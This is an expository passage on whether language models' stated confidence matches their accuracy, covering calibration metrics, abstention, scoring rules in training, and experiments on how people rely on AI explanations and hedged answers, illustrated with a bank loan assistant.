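Even if the training succeeded, the copies would differ from the assistant that the bank uses. The engineers would have implanted each copy's rule on purpose, probably with many clear examples, whereas the assistant picked up its use of postcodes from ordinary training, along with thousands of other habits. A model might learn to report an implanted rule but fail to report that it uses postcodes. The engineers would still have to check its explanations by changing the postcode on real applications.

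## Measurements of whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A loan officer who can't trust the assistant's reasons may still be able to trust its stated confidence, because the bank can check that confidence against how often the assistant's answers were right. If the two match, she could accept the refusals the assistant is highly confident about and review the others herself.

To be useful, a model's stated confidence needs both calibration and discrimination, and a model can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence, while discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

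### Ten answers, six of them right

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it states 90 per cent confidence every time, it overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The most common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), extends this comparison to answers with different figures. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

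$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \dfrac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$,

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. All ten answers fall into one bin here, so the error is $\lvert 0.6 - 0.9 \rvert = 0.30$.

If a model gets six of ten answers right and states 60 per cent confidence every time, its calibration error is zero. But Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that always states its overall accuracy gives right and wrong answers the same score. Suppose instead that the model states 80 per cent for five answers and gets four right, then states 40 per cent for the other five and gets two right. The error is again zero, but the user can now tell which five answers are more likely to be right.

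The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$\text{Brier} = \dfrac{1}{N} \sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$.

A lower score is better. If the system states 80 per cent confidence for the first group and 40 per cent for the second, the four right answers in the first group add 0.04 each and the wrong one adds 0.64. In the second group, the two right answers add 0.36 each and the three wrong ones add 0.16 each. The total is 2.00 over ten answers, so the score is 0.20. A system that always stated 60 per cent would score 0.24 on the same answers, and one that always stated 90 per cent would score 0.33.

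Researchers usually measure discrimination alone by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If every stated confidence is either 80 or 40 per cent, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, the AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.71$. A model that always states the same confidence scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

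Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the figures, a model that stated 99 and 98 per cent instead of 80 and 40 would still score 0.71. It would be badly calibrated, but the bank could correct for that by keeping a table of how often the answers given with each figure were right. If the model always stated 90 per cent, the table would not help the bank tell which answers were more likely to be right.

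One weakness of the ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. If the model swapped its two figures, stating 40 per cent for the better group and 80 for the worse, a single wide bin would give an error of zero, while two bins would give 0.40. Ten answers are also far too few for a real test. Four right answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

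### When to act on a figure

Suppose that accepting a right answer gains the user $b$, accepting a wrong one costs her $c$, and rejecting an answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it is worth $pb - (1 - p)c$ on average. She should therefore accept it when

$p > \dfrac{c}{b + c}$.

The threshold is 80 per cent if a mistake loses the user four times as much as a right answer gains, and about 67 per cent if it loses twice as much. The table shows what a user gains from the ten answers when $b = 1$ and $c = 2$.

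| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers she accepts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | All ten | −2 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | None | 0 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | The first five | 2 |

Calibration saves this user from a loss, but she gains something only when the figures also separate good answers from bad.

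The right confidence threshold depends on whose losses count. A bank loses little by refusing one applicant who would have repaid, while the applicant may lose a house. Confidence of 75 per cent in a refusal could therefore be above the bank's threshold but below the applicant's.

### Where the figures come from

The simplest measure of a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability it gives to the token for the chosen letter. This works less well for longer answers, because a model can divide its probability among many wordings of the same fact. Companies that run closed models may not reveal these probabilities.

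Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This requires no access to the model's internals, but each repetition costs money. Researchers can also prompt the model to state its confidence along with its answer, or to estimate in a separate step afterwards the probability that the answer is true, which they call P(True).

Token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, on vast amounts of text, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. This stage penalizes a model more when it gave less probability to the text that actually followed. If the model's high probabilities were systematically too high, scaling them down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them. Consistent with this account, OpenAI's 2023 measurements found that GPT-4's probabilities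 for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

Early studies disagreed about how well stated confidence matches accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of them. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models could sometimes judge their own answers through P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, after training on human feedback, a model's stated confidence could match its accuracy better than its token probabilities did. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested more ways of asking and found that models were systematically overconfident, that wording had large effects, and that no method was always best.

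### Stated figures against token probabilities

Newer measurements help explain the disagreement. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. After answering, each model rated its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10 per cent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 per cent).

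| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, raw token probability | ECE, corrected token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In three of the four models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the raw token probabilities, consistent with Tian and colleagues' findings. The corrected probabilities had much lower errors than stated confidence (0.03 to 0.11, against 0.16 to 0.27), but the comparison is unfair because Kumaran and colleagues adjusted the probabilities using a separate set of 1,000 questions and did not adjust stated confidence.

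The adjustment, called temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For GPT-4o the best constant was 4.1. If two options had scores 4.1 apart, the model would give the higher-scoring one a probability of 98 per cent, and the adjustment would reduce this to 73 per cent.

When Kumaran and colleagues corrected the stated figures too, by fitting each phrase to the share of answers that had been right, the calibration errors fell to 0.03 or less. This improvement means little, because GPT-4o's phrases barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The correction mostly replaces the phrases with numbers close to the model's overall accuracy, much like the model that always states 60 per cent. Neither correction can improve how well the figures rank right answers above wrong ones, so the difference in AUROC is more informative.

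These four models are no longer among the strongest, and they had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first.

### Small models that are almost always sure

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. They were right 16 to 29 per cent of the time, but their average stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Stated confidence was least reliable on these hard questions, where a user would most need it. On four easier tests, it was about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

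With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence figure in only 0.2 per cent of its responses to one test. A program that dropped the other responses would calculate the model's calibration score from one answer in 500.

Confidence measured from token probabilities also depends on how researchers calculate it. Suppose a model gives 9 per cent to the letter B, 1 per cent to the other valid letters combined, and 90 per cent to words such as "The" that would begin a sentence. Its confidence in B is 9 per cent if researchers count all tokens, but 90 per cent if they count only the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that switching between these definitions changed the calibration error by 0.15 on average, and in one case from 0.89 to 0.07. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different errors for the same model.

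A model's activations may contain information about whether its answers are right that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7 per cent of its answers, though only 57.2 per cent were right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on the same questions. A bank could use such a classifier if it ran its own copy of a model, but not if it only received text from a supplier.

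### Two commercial models in September 2026

Meyer and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and compared three sources of confidence. The confidence that the models stated with their answers matched their accuracy closely, with a calibration error of 0.05 for Sonnet and 0.03 for DeepSeek. It also separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, respectively. P(True), for which the models judged their answers afterwards, separated them about as well, but it was too low for DeepSeek, averaging 78 per cent when 91 per cent of the answers were right.

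Agreement among repeated answers was the weakest signal, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.77 for DeepSeek. The researchers asked each question three more times and counted how many new answers matched the first. All three matched for two of Sonnet's eight wrong answers and four of DeepSeek's nine. A model that has learned something false, for instance about where the ambulance was invented, will probably repeat it every time.

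The low calibration errors are less impressive because the questions were easy. Sonnet was right 92 per cent of the time, so it could have reached an error of zero by stating 92 per cent confidence in every answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a more useful measure. Always stating 92 per cent would have scored 0.074, while Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.049. Its agreement scores did much worse than either, at 0.148.

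Sonnet also made only eight mistakes. One more, with higher confidence than in any of its right answers, would have lowered its AUROC from 0.94 to about 0.83. The results show that stated confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones in a recent model, but they don't show how well it works on hard questions, where the smaller models failed.

Rewording the request changed the confidence figures even when the answer stayed the same. For example, asking for the probability that an answer is wrong should give the same information as asking for the probability that it is right. Across two such rewordings, P(True) shifted by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4 to 9 per cent of the answers crossed a threshold of 80 per cent. A bank that measured calibration with one wording would have to keep using it, because a different wording might lead its officers to accept different answers.

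### Whether models act on their confidence

A model can also show its uncertainty by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. They told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it was right 63.7 per cent of the time. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 per cent of the questions and was right on 69.1 per cent of the rest.

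Accuracy rose only a little, even though the model left many questions unanswered. For every 100 questions, it withheld about 34 right answers and about 23 wrong ones. By the threshold rule, withholding them would benefit a user only if a wrong answer harmed her more than about one and a half times as much as a right answer helped her.

GPT-4o's corrected token probability from the first round predicted whether it would abstain much better than did the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily Wikipedia could supply relevant information. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77 per cent. Its stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

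To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, much as Lindsey did when injecting concepts. They added or subtracted the difference between the model's average activations on 25 questions it had answered confidently and on 25 it had answered less confidently. The abstention rate was 66.5 per cent when they lowered confidence most and 7.0 per cent when they raised it most.

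This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it may not isolate confidence. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so their intervention may have acted partly on the tendency to choose the fifth option. Changing a model's confidence this way also doesn't make it better informed. When they raised Gemma's confidence, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

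A bank might set the threshold itself by telling the assistant to decide only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. The models responded to such instructions, but imprecisely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 per cent, it should have answered under any threshold below 80, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers rephrased the instruction. The bank would do better to collect the confidence figures and apply the threshold in its own software.

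### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper attributes such behaviour partly to the first stage of training. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can only memorize them, and many birthdays appear just once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear just once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 per cent wrong after this stage.

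A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". The paper argues that models rarely do so because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examined marked answers only as right or wrong.

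The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and make the penalty for a mistake match it. The model would get 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and lose $t/(1 - t)$ points for a wrong answer. With probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

$p - (1 - p)\dfrac{t}{1 - t}$,

which is positive only when $p > t$. This is the user's threshold rule again, with $b = 1$ and $c = t/(1 - t)$. A target of 80 per cent means a penalty of 4, and a target of 90 per cent means a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3.)

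The change would reverse the ranking of some models. Under ordinary marking, the model that was right on four of its five answers at 80 per cent confidence and two of its five at 40 per cent scores 6 by answering everything and 4 by answering only the five at 80 per cent. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, it scores −2 by answering everything and 2 by answering only those five.

The question has to state the target. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under some penalty for wrong answers, and there would be no way to tell which had answered better. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the goal as "behavioral calibration", in which a model shows its uncertainty by choosing whether to answer or abstain. A tester can measure this without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

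Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, calls the work entirely theoretical. Wang and colleagues provide some experimental support. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward only for right answers. Its calibration error hardly changed on mathematics, falling from 0.34 to 0.32, and rose from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects. Such a reward does not penalize confidence in wrong answers. But the experiment did not test whether penalties for mistakes would make models abstain when they should.

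New marking rules would also leave another cause in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to build an automatic judge that scores a model's answers during training. If the judge picks up this preference, training will reward confident wording even when the answer is wrong.

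### Training with a scoring rule

Damani and colleagues (2026) put the confidence figure into the reward itself. Their method gives each answer

$R = z - (c - z)^2$,

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90 per cent earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90 per cent costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 10 per cent costs only 0.01.

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, this term subtracts $p(1 - p) + (c - p)^2$ from the reward on average, which is smallest when the model states $c = p$. The first term is needed because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. With both terms, a model that states $c = p$ gets an average reward of $p - p(1 - p) = p^2$, which rises with its chance of being right.

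Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on mathematics problems, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. They also tried a version with a preparatory training stage first.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
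| Reward for right answers only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Reward with the scoring rule | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Preparation, then the scoring rule | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The scoring rule helped a great deal on mathematics, but the model still tended to state a few high confidence figures. Its accuracy fell by 39.1 per cent from an easier set of problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7 per cent.

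The reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from the rewards its own responses receive, so it learns little about confidence levels it rarely states. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated less than 50 per cent confidence in under 5 per cent of their responses. If a model states 95 per cent almost every time, it will seldom learn that stating 30 per cent would have earned a higher reward on a hard problem.

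The preparatory stage gives the model examples of the missing confidence figures. Wang and colleagues had it answer each question 50 times, then set a target for each answer halfway between the share it got right and that answer's own score, which was 100 per cent if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solved a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the target would be 70 per cent for a right answer and 20 per cent for a wrong one. Across all 50 attempts, these targets average 40 per cent, which is the model's success rate. They then chose the examples so that every level of confidence appeared equally often.

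Cacioli had reached the same conclusion after an original plan failed. The plan was to train Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets taken from ten attempts at each question, using only questions that the model usually got right. Almost all the targets were high as a result, and training reduced the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.51. When a second attempt included questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.77.

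The repaired model stated a confidence of either 5 or 95 per cent for nearly every answer. It was right on 22.3 per cent of the answers it rated at 5 per cent and 77.1 per cent of those it rated at 95 per cent, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones but was still too extreme. The share of trivia questions it answered correctly also fell, from 57.2 to 49.7 per cent. Cacioli had announced the first plan in advance but not the second, and treats the later result as exploratory.

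### Hedging in words

People who are unsure usually write "probably" or "I think" rather than give a number. A model's use of these phrases can be calibrated too, provided that each phrase consistently goes with about the same rate of correct answers. A developer could measure how often answers marked "highly likely" are right and publish the figure.

Kumaran and colleagues gave models ten phrases with fixed ranges, and the models still chose badly among them. Training can improve these choices. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen3-8B using only the labels "low", "medium" and "high". On mathematics, the labels had an AUROC of 0.74 with the scoring rule alone and 0.80 with the preparatory stage, compared with 0.82 and 0.86 for percentages. Three labels lose some information because they can't rank two answers that are both "high". On other subjects, with the scoring rule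 alone, the labels had a calibration error of 0.24, compared with more than 0.30 for percentages.

Confidence labels such as "high" are harder to act on than percentages. If "high" covers everything above 70 per cent, an officer with a threshold of 80 per cent can't tell which of those answers to accept. She may also take a label to mean that the model is more accurate than its record supports, and only experiments with people can measure this effect.

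These labels came after the answer, in a fixed place, whereas ordinary hedges appear mid-sentence and may apply to only one of several claims. A model could also learn to add "probably" to everything, which wouldn't help readers judge which answers are more reliable. Hedges are useful for this only if hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

### Where calibration breaks down

A model calibrated on one subject may be badly calibrated on another. Even with the preparatory stage, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. The simpler corrections may not carry over to new subjects either, since Kumaran and colleagues fitted and tested theirs on questions from the same collection.

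A single confidence figure for a long answer can't show which part is wrong. If a biography contains five claims, each with an independent 92 per cent chance of being right, all five are right only 66 per cent of the time. A model can instead attach a figure to each claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash do this for five claims about each of 20 people. Another model compared the claims with Wikipedia, and the researchers checked every claim it marked as false.

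Average confidence was 92 per cent for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83 per cent for the five that it contradicted. A reader who accepted claims with at least 80 per cent confidence would probably have accepted some of the false ones, and one false claim had a confidence of at least 90 per cent. Five false claims are too few for a reliable average. The checking was also difficult, since 15 of the 20 claims that the other model first marked as false turned out to be supported or impossible to settle from the article.

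All these measures require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which can be hard even for trivia. Meyer and colleagues dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is in dispute, and found that the official marking had wrongly rejected seven of the two models' answers. When a marker rejects a right answer that the model gave confidently, it is counted as overconfidence. For advice, matters of taste and many moral questions, there may be no correct answer against which to check the model's confidence. A model could still predict how many experts would agree with it, and researchers could check that prediction, but 60 per cent would then mean the share of experts expected to agree, not the chance of being right.

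A bank often can't tell whether a loan decision was correct. If the assistant refuses an applicant with 90 per cent confidence and the officer accepts the refusal, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The bank can test the assistant on past loans, but earlier officers approved those borrowers, who may differ from the applicants the assistant now refuses. To measure directly whether the assistant's confidence in its refusals matches its accuracy, the bank would have to grant some of the refused loans, chosen at random, and wait to see who repaid them.

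## Experiments on when people rely on explanations and stated confidence

Even if the bank ran that trial and found the assistant's confidence figures accurate, the loan officer might use them badly. She might accept every refusal that came with a sensible explanation, or overrule good advice because she distrusts machines. To study how people use advice, researchers give them questions with known answers and advice that is sometimes wrong. In the standard design, each person answers alone, sees the system's answer and then answers again. Researchers need the first answer because someone who agrees with the advice may have already held that view. Some experiments skip the first answer and compare separate groups, or ask people how likely the system's answer is to be right.

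Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A change that makes people better at one can easily make them worse at the other.

### Why more trust is not the goal

In an invented example, three groups of loan officers decide the same 100 applications, and the assistant's advice is right for 80 of them. An officer who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision.

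| What the officers see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 | 70 |
| A persuasive paragraph | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95 | 77 |
| Evidence they can check | 66 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 70 | 82 |

The persuasive paragraph improves the officers' decisions only because they now accept almost every recommendation from an assistant that is usually right. They no longer spot its mistakes, and would have done slightly better by accepting all 100 recommendations without reading them. Only the officers with checkable evidence do better than the assistant would alone. They accept no more of its advice than the officers who see only the recommendation, so a bank that measured average trust would miss the improvement.

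*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reviews the work behind measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Schemmer and colleagues (2022), for example, proposed this approach and argued that existing measures, such as how much weight people give to advice, don't show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

An overall gain in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small and tested the researchers' own system. If the system was usually right, the volunteers could have gained much of that accuracy just by agreeing with it more often.

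### Advice from older systems

Before language models became common, the advice in these experiments usually came from systems built for a single task. They explained an answer by highlighting parts of the input or listing how much each factor counted. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations made people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not its answer was right.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that when people saw confidence scores, their trust followed the scores but their decisions became no more accurate. Palod and colleagues attribute this to people being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. If the loan assistant is right in eight of every ten refusals it makes with 80 per cent confidence, an officer who accepts all ten gets eight right, the same as the assistant alone. She can use the score to choose which refusals to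 re-examine, but her decisions become more accurate only if she then finds something the assistant missed. Meyer and colleagues add that people may trust a precise number too much even when it is accurate on average.

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice, for instance by asking them to commit to an answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, concluded that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance. But a measure that makes people reject wrong advice may also make them reject right advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of changing how people use language models' advice and found that these reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance.

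*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only when it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose the assistant writes that the repayments would take 45 per cent of the applicant's income, and cites the payslip page it used. The officer can check the figure in a minute and will notice if the assistant has read a monthly income as a yearly one. If the assistant writes only that the applicant's finances look stretched, the officer can only judge whether the sentence sounds right.

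### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

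The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Participants also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of them and PaLM 2 on 50 per cent. Anyone who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have been too confident. But this doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

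The other 179 participants saw altered explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or nothing. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at judging whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the opening statement alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the opening statement regardless of how sure the model was.

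To estimate the effect of accurate opening words, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the words matched the model's confidence. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers simulated this from existing data, no participant used a model that hedged accurately throughout. People who used such a model might learn to pay more attention to its hedges.

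Even when the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Readers warned that an answer is doubtful still don't know the right one. The loan officer is better placed because she can telephone the applicant's employer.

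### What a hedge does to the reader

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows how strongly people react to the few words that open an answer. It recorded how often people relied on answers introduced in different ways, in what Steyvers and colleagues describe as a simulated trivia task with no real model output.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
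| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. People also relied on "I would answer it's" about two thirds of the time, although the phrase doesn't indicate any level of certainty. People may therefore place a good deal of trust by default in a model that never hedges.

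Hedges help most when the model puts them on wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without hedges, and with the 68 per cent reliance in the table, a reader would rely on about 54 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If the model wrote "I'm not sure, maybe it's" before 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, the reader would rely on 49 right answers and 7 wrong ones. If it put the same 18 hedges on answers at random, the reader would rely on fewer right answers (45) and more wrong ones (11).

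Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of hedges in a preregistered experiment. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the search engine hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also relied less on its wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves.

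Better decisions are a stronger result than the better estimates Steyvers and colleagues found. The results may differ because most adults know something about common illnesses, so when the system expressed doubt, they had more knowledge of their own to use than people answering physics questions did.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Researchers usually measure how plausible an explanation is by asking people to rate it or comparing it with one written by a person. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a single human explanation is a poor standard when people can reasonably explain the same decision in different ways. People who label hate speech, for example, may disagree about both the label and the reasons. A high plausibility rating is also ambiguous, because a plausible explanation is welcome when the answer is right but harmful when it is wrong. Researchers therefore need to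 test explanations of both right and wrong answers.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions about everyday life, half about social situations and half about general common sense. One asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For the answer "bedroom", GPT-4o wrote one argument in favor (bedrooms are private and quiet) and one against (people often share their homes). Paid participants saw one possible answer at a time, with an argument for it, an argument against it or both, and rated it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings by people who had seen no arguments.

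These are the averages for the questions about social situations.

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by almost half a point, and an argument against a right answer lowered that answer's rating by well over a point. Every kind of argument also narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. On the general common-sense questions, the gap fell from 1.94 without arguments to between 1.05 and 1.46 with them.

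Even an argument for the right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners take this to mean it is only plausible. The participants could already judge where people listen to the radio, and the arguments only gave them reasons to doubt what they knew. On average, they still rated right answers higher than wrong ones, and they weren't asked to act on their ratings.

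In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied what might happen if someone deliberately used explanations to make wrong answers convincing. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions, each with an answer and an explanation from a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main basis for that trust, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

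Participants relied on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, compared with 4.47 and 5.76 when they relied on their own knowledge. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

The paper's claim that trust was "nearly identical" applies only to people who said they relied on the explanation. People who recognized a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude them from this group. Across all cases, people trusted right answers slightly more than wrong ones, by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, so the experiment shows how far good arguments for wrong answers can mislead people, but not how often ordinary ones do.

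People may be no better at noticing an unfaithful explanation than at noticing a wrong answer. Palod and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers can't judge an explanation's faithfulness from its text.

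### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in an experiment with five groups of 25 high school graduates. The questions came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but seldom enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

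| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

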